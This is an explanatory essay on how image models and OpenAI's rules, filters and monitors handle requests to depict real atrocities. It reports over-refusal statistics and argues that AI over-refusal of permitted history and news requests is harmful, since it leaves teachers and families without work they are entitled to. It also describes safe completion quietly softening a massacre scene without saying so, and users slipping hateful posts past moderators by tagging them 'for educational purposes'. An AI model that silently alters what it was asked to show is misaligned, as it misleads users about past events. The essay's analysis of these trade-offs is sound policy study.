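# How generative models should handle depictions of real atrocities for journalism and memory

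## What is being asked for, and what a generated picture can and cannot show

A generative image model makes a new picture from a written request, or prompt. The picture may resemble a painting, a diagram or a photograph. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some users ask for pictures of atrocities, meaning large-scale or extreme violence against people who cannot defend themselves, such as a massacre, a war crime or a genocide. Their reasons are often good. Lessons, news reports and memorials rely on pictures, and pictures of atrocities are often scarce because perpetrators tend to hide what they do and victims seldom have cameras. A model can supply one within a minute or so. But a lifelike picture of a massacre looks like evidence of how it happened, although nobody gathered evidence to make the picture.

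The requests vary. A teacher may want a scene for a history lesson. *Exploring AI Image Generators like Ideogram.ai in the History classroom* (Hickey, 2024), on the Irish schools site Scoilnet, gives a lesson plan in which pupils choose an important event with little visual documentation, write three to five prompts for it, and present the results beside real sources, criticising the accuracy of each. A news editor may need a picture for a report of killings in a town that no photographer has reached. A museum curator may need a panel showing a building that the perpetrators blew up. The American artist Phillip Toledano has attempted a similar reconstruction of a battle, using AI to remake the Robert Capa photographs of the 1944 Normandy landings that were destroyed in a laboratory accident, according to *Mesterséges intelligenciával pótolták Robert Capa megsemmisült normandiai fotóit* (2026),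 an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor.

A granddaughter may want a portrait of a victim who left a name but no picture. Someone else may own an old photograph and want it colourised or animated. Germany's Social Democrats have used AI to make a woman persecuted by the Nazis speak. Ginsburg (2026) condemns this as a sacrilege in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*. An old photograph gives the model something real to start from, but for the portrait or a scene for a lesson, the model may have only the user's words.

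### How a prompt becomes a picture

Many image models work by diffusion, which Isola (2023), in *Generative Models of Images*, compares to gas escaping from a burst balloon. Developers take a real picture and add random noise in small steps until only noise remains. They repeat this with a great many pictures and train a network to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and runs the steps in reverse until an image forms. In symbols, if z₀ is the original picture (usually in compressed form) and ε is random noise, the noisy version at step t is

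z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

where α shrinks and σ grows as the noise takes over. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the prompt, and estimates the noise so that the program can remove it. The prompt has an effect because developers also train on pictures paired with text.

The event is not among those inputs. Isola explains that the noise determines everything the text leaves open, such as the camera angle or exactly what the figures are doing, while training keeps the result close to the pictures the developers supplied. Running the program again with new noise produces a picture of the same massacre with a different village square, different victims and perhaps a different number of dead.

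Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, studied when such details settle. They trained a language model to read the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps and answer questions about the finished picture, including questions about things the prompt never mentioned. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" specified no colour, and the letter came out dark green. The language model could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well at step 6, while its accuracy on clothing, hair, textures and colours rose much more in the later steps. This timing is only suggestive, because the language model may have missed details that were already there early on. In a picture of an execution, clothing includes the uniforms that show which army appears to be doing the killing.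 If the prompt doesn't specify them, the image model generates them from random noise and what it learned from other pictures.

OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike its earlier diffusion model DALL·E. An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. The difference matters little here because, according to Isola, all these methods work by making outputs that look like the training data.

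Chat products add a step before the drawing. OpenAI tells developers that the chat model automatically rewrites the user's prompt. In its example, a user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style". A request for a deportation scene could likewise gain a mood, a season or a crowd that the user never specified. The extra step can also add facts about the real event. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web before drawing. Users can also supply reference photographs. But no search result specifies where every person stood, so the model still fills in the missing details.

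*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this filling-in *attribute hallucination*. For example, a prompt for "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) measured this tendency for scenes from the past in *Synthetic History*. They had three open models make 30,000 pictures from plain prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 1930s", and used a classifier to sort the pictures by style. Depending on the model, between 73 and 79 percent of the 1930s pictures were black and white, though the prompts hadn't asked for that. When the researchers told one of the models to aim for photorealism and avoid monochrome, about half of its 1930s pictures came out as paintings.

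When asked for a scene from the 1930s, the models reproduce the look of surviving photographs rather than the colours people saw at the time, so a user may well get something resembling an archive print without having wanted one. The same study also found a laptop in an image set in the 1930s and a smartphone in one set in the 1950s. OpenAI says its newer models have much better knowledge of the world, but its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, written for the model it released in November 2026, still tells developers to check clothing, staging and surroundings for historical accuracy.

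Text-to-image models always return a picture, even for terms unknown to the model, as Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) point out in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. In more than 750,000 Midjourney images, they found that unrelated prompts could produce near-identical "default images". The name of a village massacre that barely appears in the training data could also produce one. The user would get a polished picture of some place, with no sign in it that the name had no effect.

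### The photograph as a trace

In a photograph, by contrast, light from the people and things in front of the lens marks the film or sensor and records details that nobody chose, such as a shop sign, a shadow or a badge on a sleeve. An investigator can use these details to work out the place, the time of day or the military unit. A shop sign in a generated picture is evidence only of what the training pictures looked like.

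A photograph records what was in front of the camera, but it can still mislead. In *Teaching with images*, Umbach and Mills (2023) studied Holocaust photographs in 30 history textbooks from British schools and in popular online teaching materials. A few of these print one or both of two pictures from the death camp at Auschwitz-Birkenau. One shows prisoners putting a body into an oven, and the other shows children in oversized prisoner uniforms between rows of barbed wire. Both scenes were re-staged after the camp was liberated, and none of the captions mentions this. Umbach and Mills argue that the picture of the children re-stages something that never existed, because the SS sent young children straight to the gas chambers and did not put them in uniform. One teacher used this picture to introduce the topic, and it looked trustworthy because it came from a reputable textbook.

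Cropping can mislead without altering anything that remains in the frame. The shooting photograph that appears most often in the sample has been cropped to show only one mother, her child and the man holding a gun to her head. The photographer's own framing can also mislead. The well-known picture of a boy at gunpoint in the Warsaw ghetto was taken by a Nazi propaganda unit, and the series it belongs to keeps the massive military force out of view. Captions seldom correct this. "Ovens at Auschwitz", for example, omits who took the picture and when. Facing History's *How to Choose the Right Images When Teaching about Genocide* asks teachers to explain who took such pictures and why, since Nazis took some of the most common ghetto photographs.

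Even so, the re-staged photograph records that children stood behind that wire in front of a camera. Historians established when they did so through the picture's provenance, meaning its documented origin and what people have done to it since. A synthetic image, which is a picture or video that a generative model made wholly or in its essential parts, also has a provenance, but it leads back to a prompt and a computer.

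### Generating, editing, retrieving, describing

Any of these might serve someone who asks for "a picture" of an atrocity, but they carry quite different risks. Generating a picture produces a synthetic image, which has the gaps already described.

Editing starts from the genuine record, meaning photographs, film, documents, objects and testimony from the event or its witnesses. It is easy to underestimate how much an edit can change. OpenAI's guide tells developers to check the rest of an edited image against the original for unintended changes, and to paste the approved edit back into the original if some part must stay exactly the same. So a prisoner's portrait may come back from colouring with a slightly different face, and the colours are guesses. Animation adds more, because the model invents all the movement before and after the moment the photograph was taken. A history teacher who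 had students alter historical images concluded, in an article for the American Historical Association, that the exercise underscored how easy manipulation is.

Retrieving means finding a real picture and showing it unchanged. *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) describes the move from retrieving material to generating it as a profound change in how people memorialise atrocities. AI can do both, and the difference is clearest with faces. Israel National News' *How 32,000 lost faces of Holocaust victims were uncovered* (2026) reports that a Jerusalem entrepreneur used AI to match more than 32,000 faces to the names of victims recorded at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. The Yeshiva World's *RESTORING FACES* (2026) calls these potential matches between photographs in European archives and Yad Vashem's records. The more cautious wording is better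 because a wrong match would give a victim a stranger's face. But an archivist can check a match against documents, which is impossible with an invented face.

A text-only model can describe an event in words. With a search tool, it can also find genuine pictures and tell the user where they are and who took them. It cannot make a photorealistic image, one that looks like a photograph or camera footage whatever its origin, but it can draw by writing code. It can use SVG, a picture format that lists shapes with their positions and colours as text, to produce a map of a ghetto's boundary, a timeline of deportations or the plan of a camp. A reader who doubts a line can find the instruction that drew it and ask what source it is based on. Such a diagram may be wrong, but few people will mistake it for something a witness recorded.

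If the maker bases a drawing on evidence and states the sources, it is a reconstruction. The term also covers physical models and animations made after the event. A language model can make up a survivor's testimony about as easily as an image model can make up a face.

### Fabrication and historical erasure

Fabrication means making a picture, recording or testimony that passes for part of the genuine record. The maker may not intend this, since a label marking the file as generated can be lost when someone copies it. Ynetnews' *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth* examines a picture that spread online as a photograph of a Nazi camp. Few real images are available for comparison. The 92 in an SS album from 1940 and 1941 show a completely different environment, and the handful of photographs from just after liberation do not match the picture either. The viral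 picture was sharper and better composed than any of them and gathered the familiar camp symbols into one frame. The article infers from this, and from similar posts by the same account, that AI very probably made it. Possin (2026), in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, collected 100 such concentration-camp posts in about two months, and Summers, in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, found invented portraits of real survivors.

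A fabricated picture can serve denial, the claim that an atrocity did not happen, and distortion, which misrepresents its scale, victims or perpetrators. It may distort even when its maker means well, as with the children in uniform. It helps denial indirectly, because once people learn that it is fake, deniers can cite it against real pictures. In DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025), the AI researcher Toby Walsh warns that people stop believing what is real as well as what is fake. Guilty parties can then dismiss true evidence as synthetic, an advantage called the *liar's dividend*.

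OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* acknowledges that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events. The company marks its pictures with Content Credentials and a watermark. Content Credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, are signed data attached to a file that state how it was made and edited. The watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself that software can detect.

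Historical erasure is the loss of an event from public view because someone removes or blocks its record, or never shows it. Only four authentic photographs of the mass murder at Birkenau exist. Prisoners took them secretly, at enormous risk, from inside a gas chamber while others stood guard, and the pictures are blurred and hard to read. Among the materials that Umbach and Mills studied, only a textbook from University College London prints any of the four, and it prints just one. Other books print the re-staged oven scene. This clearer substitute had replaced the authentic photographs decades before image models existed, which suggests that fabrication can contribute to erasure. Vivid synthetic images could push the genuine record further out of sight.

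Digitisation alone does not prevent this. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) observes that there is more high-quality information about genocides than ever before, but that memorial institutions still have trouble getting it to audiences. Platforms add to the problem when they delete war footage, and AI models may add to it through over-refusal, which is refusing requests that the provider's own rules allow. A refusal does not delete anything from an archive, and how much harm it does depends largely on what the model offers with it. A pupil who asks for a picture of the killing at Birkenau might get nothing, or might be directed to the four photographs and told who took them.

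## What providers' rules allow and how their filters apply them

A refusal counts as over-refusal only if the provider's own rules allow the request. Each company writes its own rules, so a prompt that fails with one company's model may succeed with another's. OpenAI publishes rules for its users, rules for its models and test results for its filters. Readers can use these to trace most of the steps between a request for a massacre scene and the finished picture.

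### Rules for users and rules for models

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit using the company's tools for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", for deceit or for impersonation. These bans apply to how a picture is used rather than what it shows. A curator who generates a picture of an execution for an exhibition commits no violence and, if the label is honest, deceives nobody, but someone who posts the same picture as a leaked photograph breaks the rule against deceit.

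The policies contain no general exception for education, documentary work or news. OpenAI may instead grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only that partner and use. The only example OpenAI gives is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A large memorial institution could presumably ask for an exception, but a teacher preparing next week's lesson realistically could not.

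Some other bans could affect people with good motives. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a memorial might break the rules by testing whether the image tool would produce pictures for deniers. The company also prohibits political campaigning with its tools, which would affect any party that wanted to make a victim of the Nazis appear to speak, as Germany's Social Democrats did.

The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, makes an exception for history and news (OpenAI, 2025). The October 2025 version bars models from generating "extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. The rule covers text, sound and pictures, and it permits a graphic scene from a documented massacre in an appropriate context.

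The Spec treats hateful and extremist material in a similar way. The model must not demean protected groups or praise violent extremists, but it may depict such material for critical or educational purposes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of the harm. The acceptable answer quotes a line from a 1930s leaflet, identifies it as propaganda and explains why it dehumanises people, while the unacceptable answer gives the same line without critical framing.

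That test is harder to apply to pictures. A Nazi flag over the square in a deportation scene is there for a good historical reason, but the caption or conversation that explains it is lost when someone copies the file.

OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override the rules on hate and extremism. OpenAI can vary the rule on gore, for example according to a user's age, but users and outside developers can't. So a museum that builds its own app on OpenAI's models can't switch the gore rule off. It can only supply the historical context that the exception requires. But anyone can type "for a museum", and the model has no good way to check whether it's true. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to the output.

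The Spec has a separate rule for material that users supply. The model may translate, summarise or reformat it even when it could not have written such content unprompted, as long as it adds nothing disallowed and doesn't infer missing parts. This allows someone to have a brutal testimony translated. The tasks OpenAI lists mostly concern text, and the reasoning behind the rule doesn't extend well to photographs. Animating a photograph of a hanging, unlike translating its caption, requires the model to invent the movements of a dying person.

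OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. The exception for history and news probably remains, but a newsroom planning to rely on it should check the current wording.

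Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Requests for pictures of atrocities are often difficult. The same review contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A museum that thinks a refusal was wrong can cite a written rule. A model that relies more on judgment might handle an unforeseen request better, but the museum would find its answer harder to predict.

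### Real people and minors

OpenAI prohibits using "someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without their consent" where people could mistake the result for something authentic. A charcoal sketch of a general on trial would probably be allowed, because it wouldn't look like a photograph.

An older page, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), is stricter. It forbids editing a picture of any real person without their explicit consent. Taken literally, this would stop a granddaughter from colourising the portrait of a murdered relative, since the dead can't consent. Under the same policy, hiding the use of AI counts as misleading others.

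It is unclear whether that page still applies. It was last updated in July 2025, and OpenAI's index of its policies, *Terms & policies*, does not list it. Part of the page concerns the public feed of Sora, a video product that has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). A museum would do better to work from the usage policies, but a filter may still enforce something like the older rule.

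OpenAI tried to block all pictures of public figures in its DALL·E series. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes a looser rule. The new model could depict adult public figures unless they opted out, and OpenAI gave educational, historical and satirical uses as reasons. The company still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors.

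Nothing in the card prevents politicians accused of war crimes from opting out. If one opted out, a newspaper could no longer use the tool to illustrate its trial coverage with the defendant's face, though it could still print a real photograph.

Famous dead people depend on others to object to fake videos of them. Users of Sora 2 made fake videos of historical figures, MPR News (2025) reported, and OpenAI later blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Gizmodo's *OpenAI blocks users from making AI videos of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that King's daughter Bernice had publicly asked people to stop. Few victims of a village massacre have a relative a technology company would listen to.

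Stricter rules apply to users who are minors, as most pupils in history lessons are. OpenAI prohibits exposing minors to graphic violent content and adds a set of under-18 principles to the Model Spec. A teacher might therefore obtain a picture that the same prompt would not produce on a pupil's account. If the picture is graphic, showing it to the class could break the usage policies, even if the Model Spec allows it in historical contexts. Lesson plans in which pupils write the prompts, such as Hickey's, need subjects that work within these limits.

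When OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator, it blocked users from editing uploaded photographs of children but let them generate photorealistic images of fictional children. This makes sense as a protection against child abuse, which was the danger OpenAI had in mind. But it is backwards for remembrance, because it stopped a family from restoring the portrait of a murdered child while letting them generate an invented one.

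The ban also affected some pictures of adults. OpenAI used a classifier to sort uploads and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In tests it recognised 97 percent of the photorealistic images of children, but about one in five of the images it put in this category did not belong there. OpenAI mentions younger-looking adults as a likely error, so a request to edit a portrait of a murdered twenty-year-old could also have been refused. The company described these as rules for the launch and said it would consider allowing edits later.

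### From the prompt to the finished picture

OpenAI applies its rules in several layers, and a request can fail at any of them. In the 2025 system, the chat model could decline to call the image tool. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says a language model checks requests against the rules before they reach the image generator.

A request that passes goes to a monitor, a separate model that OpenAI trains to reason about the content rules. The monitor examines the prompt together with any uploaded pictures, because two harmless inputs can make a harmful edit. For example, applying the instruction "remove the objects from the ditch" to a genuine archive photograph of a mass grave would produce a picture without the bodies, which deniers of the atrocity could use as evidence.

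The monitor then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This last check is necessary because the image generator fills in details the prompt leaves out. A prompt for "the square after the soldiers left" mentions no violence, but the picture might show a lot of it.

OpenAI tested its checks on prompts and pictures separately for Images 2.0. The model's standard mode produced 3,112 pictures from prompts that OpenAI had designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The check on pictures caught 598 of these and the check on prompts caught 529. Together they caught 658, which was 60 more than the picture check alone, and missed 27.

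These figures don't include acceptable images that the layers blocked by mistake. A teacher's prompt about a mass shooting in 1941 contains many of the same words as a prompt from someone who enjoys gore, so a check on the prompt seems more likely to confuse the two than a check on the finished image. OpenAI has not published the figures that would test this.

The layers also do little to check historical truth. For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorts its test results into categories such as violence and gore, hate, extremism and political content, but none is for false history. A sunny picture of well-fed prisoners playing football in a death camp need not contain any blood or hateful symbols, yet it would help a denier more than a gruesome picture would. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a user specifies the race or other attributes of the people in a scene, the model should comply "even if that means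 being historically inaccurate". That is reasonable for a costume drama, but someone else then has to check the history.

### Turning a disallowed request into an allowed picture

Older safety training mostly taught a model either to comply or to refuse. Safe completion adds a third option, in which the model produces only the part of the request that the rules allow. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to handle disallowed requests this way, but it doesn't list the changes the model makes. If a user asked for a lifelike image of soldiers shooting villagers, with open wounds, the model might draw the street afterwards, or the villagers under guard before the soldiers fire.

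In the tests, 6.7 percent of the pictures from OpenAI's thinking mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0 percent from its standard mode. After all the filters had run, the two modes were about equally safe, at 99.2 and 99.1 percent. The filters blocked many more pictures from the standard mode, so thinking mode often gives the user a picture where the standard mode would give an error message.

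Violent requests seem easier to transform into acceptable pictures than sexual ones. In OpenAI's tests of Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, 83.1 percent of the prompts designed to produce forbidden violence ended in an acceptable picture and 16.3 percent in a block. For sexual content, 10.4 percent ended in an acceptable picture and 89.1 percent in a block. OpenAI doesn't count deliberate transformations separately, so some of the acceptable pictures may come from prompts that failed to elicit forbidden content.

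A milder picture is a good compromise for a fantasy battle, but it may distort a real massacre. If the model shows three bodies instead of forty, or a solemn crowd instead of a shooting, the user gets a false picture of what happened and may not know that safety training is the reason. A plain refusal at least avoids creating a false picture. Safe completion works better for history when the picture comes with a note saying what was left out, so that a teacher can decide whether it is still worth showing.

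### The 2025 figures on violence and over-refusal

In March 2025, OpenAI generally allowed its GPT-4o image generator to depict violence in "artistic, creative or fictional contexts" but tried to prevent photorealistic graphic violence "in certain contexts", which it did not specify. This wording left it unclear whether users could depict a real atrocity for a news report, since such a picture is not fiction and isn't obviously art. Users could generate hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings if the result did not clearly praise extremism.

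OpenAI admitted that it was hard to distinguish harmful graphic violence from violence shown for creative, educational or documentary purposes. It decided to be more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E, and OpenAI's Joanne Jang defended that decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

The company then tested the system on violent, abusive or hateful imagery with 1,266 prompts from human testers and 1,627 that it had generated automatically. An automatic grader scored the results in two ways. "Not unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the rules. "Not over-refused" is the share in which it did not refuse a request that the rules allowed. For the human testers' prompts, adding refusals by the chat model raised the first score from 0.914 to 0.952 and cut the second from 0.917 to 0.795. Subtracting each score from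 one gives the rate of mistakes:

| Test prompts | Safeguards in use | Unsafe outputs per 1,000 | Over-refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | Filters only | 86 | 83 |
| From human testers | Filters and chat-model refusals | 48 | 205 |
| Automatically generated | Filters only | 41 | 111 |
| Automatically generated | Filters and chat-model refusals | 32 | 179 |

On the human testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse prevented 38 unsafe outputs per thousand but added 122 over-refusals, or about three for each unsafe output prevented. On the automatically generated prompts, it added between seven and eight over-refusals for each unsafe output prevented. This looks like a bad tradeoff for anyone with a legitimate request.

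The tradeoff may be better than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't give separate denominators for the two scores. A system can over-refuse only requests that the rules allow, and the card doesn't state how many of the 1,266 were allowed. If both scores cover all 1,266 cases, the chat model's refusals prevented about 48 unsafe outputs and added about 154 over-refusals. If instead the rules allowed only a quarter of the requests, and OpenAI calculated the over-refusal score on those and the unsafe-output score on the rest, the refusals prevented about 36 unsafe outputs and added about 39 over-refusals.

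Even so, the chat model evidently added over-refusals at a much higher rate for violent and hateful imagery than for anything else OpenAI tested. On human testers' prompts for erotic content, it added only 28 per thousand, and for instructions for illicit activities, where there were just 25 prompts, it added none.

On prompts that reflected real-world use across all the safety categories, over-refusals rose only from 4 to 7 per thousand, an increase most users would hardly have noticed. The human testers were trying to get around the safeguards. A request for a massacre scene probably falls between ordinary prompts and the testers' prompts, because its purpose is innocent but its wording resembles an attack. OpenAI did not report a separate result for historical or documentary requests, which a history teacher would need.

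### What the 2026 cards measure

The later system cards report only one side of the trade-off, how often unsafe pictures get through. For Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the violence and gore category, 0.64 percent of them ended with an unsafe picture reaching the user of the Sunburst model, compared with 1.93 percent for Images 2.0. OpenAI finds no statistically significant difference. The percentages fit a set of 467 prompts, which would mean only 3 unsafe pictures for Sunburst and 9 for Images 2.0. Flare, the other Images 2.5 model, did no better than Images 2.0.

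Neither 2026 card gives an over-refusal rate. A system that blocked every prompt containing the word "massacre" would do very well on the published measure but be useless to a historian. OpenAI may have reduced over-refusal since 2025, and safe completion is a good reason to expect that it has. In 2025, the company reported how often its filters refused allowed requests. It could do so again, preferably reporting historical and news requests separately.

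### "Real people, places or events"

In its cards for both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI warns about lifelike deepfakes, including "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events", and says that such images violate its usage policies. But those policies don't mention deepfakes and have no rule about pictures of places or events. The closest rules ban deceit and the confusing use of a person's likeness.

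Whether OpenAI's rules allow photorealistic images of real atrocities depends on what OpenAI means by a deepfake. If the term covers only pictures that someone intends to pass off as real, an honestly labelled museum panel is acceptable. But every photorealistic image of a real massacre breaks the rules, whatever the label, if the term covers any convincing picture of a sensitive event. The narrower reading fits the usage policies better and also fits the exception for history and news in the 2025 Model Spec.

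The filters may still work as if the broader reading were correct. They check a picture before anyone has added a label or caption. They can take account of a stated purpose, but they can't verify that the user will keep to it. For example, a curator and a propagandist could both use the same lifelike picture of bodies in a recognisable town.

A curator who wants to show a building that the perpetrators blew up has an easier case than a news editor who wants a scene of last week's killings in a town that no photographer has reached. The curator's picture doesn't need people or blood, and old plans may show what the building looked like. The editor wants a realistic picture of a real, sensitive and recent event, which is close to how the cards describe a deepfake. Neither card includes an example of this kind, so the editor can't know in advance whether an honest caption is enough. OpenAI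 lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly, but this helps a museum with a year to plan an exhibition more than an editor with a deadline that evening.

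## Deciding whether to help: remembrance, denial and the cost of refusing

An honest editor and a propagandist may type nearly the same prompt, and the model can't check who either of them is. But the requested picture would imply a claim about what happened, who did it and who suffered, and the model can compare that claim with what historians have established. This is often easier than guessing the user's intent.

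### What the picture would claim

In CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026), Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, cites synthetic images of "well-fed prisoners", which people make to suggest that the concentration camps weren't so bad. These images are recognizable as distortion because the SS is known to have starved its prisoners. Holocaust memorials warned in an open letter in January 2026 that people also make synthetic images to swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. A model can check for both kinds of distortion against the historical record.

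Whether a picture denies an atrocity depends on more than how the victims look. In 1944 the SS made prisoners at Theresienstadt act out a comfortable life for a propaganda film. A teacher might ask for a drawing of the filming that includes the camera crew and guards. The prisoners could look much as they would in a denier's picture, but the crew and guards would show that their comfort was staged.

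Deniers often joke rather than argue. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, collected 307 antisemitic AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 for its report *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026). About a fifth concerned the Holocaust, and these often mocked it instead of denying it outright. One video, with 162,300 likes, imitates an American morning news programme in which pizzeria workers are asked how long they would need to bake "6 million pizzas". A prompt for an interview in a pizzeria mentions no violence, so the model has to recognise the number as a reference to the Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

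Glorification is a different problem, because a picture can flatter the perpetrators even if every uniform and date in it is correct. A picture of a camp commandant in heroic light, with a slogan overhead and space left for a channel name, is a recruitment poster. A historian illustrating the same commandant would not need space for a channel name.

Where the picture will appear also matters. A user who wants a forged archive stamp, an invented photographer's credit or the label removed probably wants people to mistake the result for a genuine record. Film grain is much weaker evidence of that intent, since models add an archival look to scenes from the 1930s unasked. A respectful tone is also weak evidence that a picture won't mislead. Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* describes a viral picture of a girl on a tricycle, presented as a 13-year-old Berliner who died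 at Auschwitz, though there is no record that she existed.

### Three events, six requests

If a teacher asks for an ink drawing of a winter roll call at Buchenwald, with the prisoners as thin as survivors describe them, the model should help. It should decline if someone asks for a photorealistic picture of sturdy prisoners there laughing over full plates "to balance the propaganda", because the scene contradicts the record and the stated reason suggests that the user wants to promote denial.

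The killings in Beijing in June 1989 provide a harder pair of cases. A magazine wants an anniversary illustration of armoured vehicles and crowds on Chang'an Avenue, which is a reasonable request. Another user wants a lifelike photograph of students walking calmly out of Tiananmen Square at dawn, with a caption saying that this proves nobody died. Students did leave the square that morning after negotiating with the troops, but the caption is false because soldiers killed people, mostly on the avenues leading to the square. The model should decline to make the fake photograph and its caption, but it could draw the withdrawal with a caption that also mentions the killings.

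The last pair of requests concerns Russia's war against Ukraine. A news site asks for a clearly labelled illustration of the ruined housing blocks of Mariupol, and the model can help. Another user asks for "a professional photo" of Kyiv under attack by NATO, which never happened, and the model should decline. In *Generic visuality of war*, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025) report giving the second request to the American image generator Midjourney in March 2024. Midjourney produced an image, as it did for every prompt in their study.

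Midjourney also distorted the war when users had not asked for this. Prompts about the occupation of cities that Russia had destroyed, such as Mariupol, produced beautified pictures of intact streets and Orthodox churches. Users with no intent to mislead could therefore receive images that suit propaganda.

### What "for a lesson" is worth

As evidence of intent, the phrase is worth little. Bayes' rule shows why:

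odds of honesty after the phrase = odds before it × P(phrase | honest) / P(phrase | dishonest)

If half of honest users say their request is for a lesson and only one in ten dishonest users does, that statement multiplies the odds that a user is honest by five. But anyone can type it. Once dishonest users learn that it works, they will use it about as often as honest users do, the ratio will fall to one, and the statement will no longer be evidence of honesty. People who post hateful material already use similar phrases. CyberWell found posts that carried "#satire" or "for educational purposes" as cover against moderators.

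Most people who ask for a massacre scene are presumably honest, although no provider has published the proportion. That is a good reason to help, but counting users isn't enough to settle the decision, because their audiences differ so much in size. A lesson reaches perhaps thirty pupils. The posts in CyberWell's collection averaged roughly 100,000 views each, more than 30 million in total, so a single convincing fake could reach more people than thousands of lessons.

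A useful test is whether the picture would still be acceptable if the user had lied about its purpose. A charcoal drawing of a mass shooting usually would be, since few people would take it for evidence, so it hardly matters whether the user is really a teacher. A photorealistic image of bodies in a recognisable town often wouldn't be, so an unverified claim about its purpose shouldn't be enough to obtain it, though a verified newsroom or museum account might be.

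The stated purpose is more useful as a specification for the image than as evidence of intent. A lesson has an age group, a topic and someone who will explain the picture, so the model can make something that suits a classroom, perhaps a drawing with the event, the date and the word "illustration" inside the frame. A teacher loses almost nothing by this, but a denier would have to alter the picture before misusing it. If the user then asks the model to remove the caption and add phone-camera blur, that request is much stronger evidence of intent than "for a lesson" was.

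### The case against broad refusal

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, accepts that symbols such as the swastika carry a painful history. But Jang argues that banning them completely "could erase meaningful conversations", because they also appear in educational and cultural settings. For example, if a ban kept Nazi insignia out of a textbook picture of a deportation, pupils would see a crowd boarding a train but nothing to identify the state responsible.

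Jang also notes that a refusal can insult people. OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as making someone's eyes "look more Asian", which implied that looking Asian was offensive. Refusing to draw Tutsi victims of the Rwandan genocide might likewise imply that there is something indecent about the victims.

The harm done by refusing is also hard to see, as Jang points out. Newspapers report on harmful fakes, but not on the lesson a teacher gave up on after a model refused to help. A company that responds to complaints will hear mostly about the fakes and will tend to refuse too much, even if everyone there means well.

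Refusing by topic also stops the wrong people. Teachers and survivors' families use plain words such as "gas chamber" and "mass grave", which the makers of the pizza video didn't need. Determined deniers can run models on their own computers, where no provider's filter applies. When the perpetrators kept every camera away, people remembering the crime have no photographs to turn to, and a blanket refusal leaves it hidden.

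When social media companies use software to remove violent material regardless of why someone posted it, they can lose evidence of atrocities. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and it removed many videos that Syrians had uploaded to document attacks on civilians. *Video Unavailable*, a Human Rights Watch report from September 2020, found that 619 of the 5,396 pieces of online content that the organization's publications had cited as evidence of possible abuses, or 11 percent, were gone. By June 2020 the Syrian Archive, a project of the nonprofit Mnemonic, had saved copies of 1,748,374 YouTube videos, and 361,061 of the originals, or 21 percent, were no longer online. Uploaders may have deleted some of these themselves. Such footage can be important evidence. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli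 relied heavily on videos of killings from social media.

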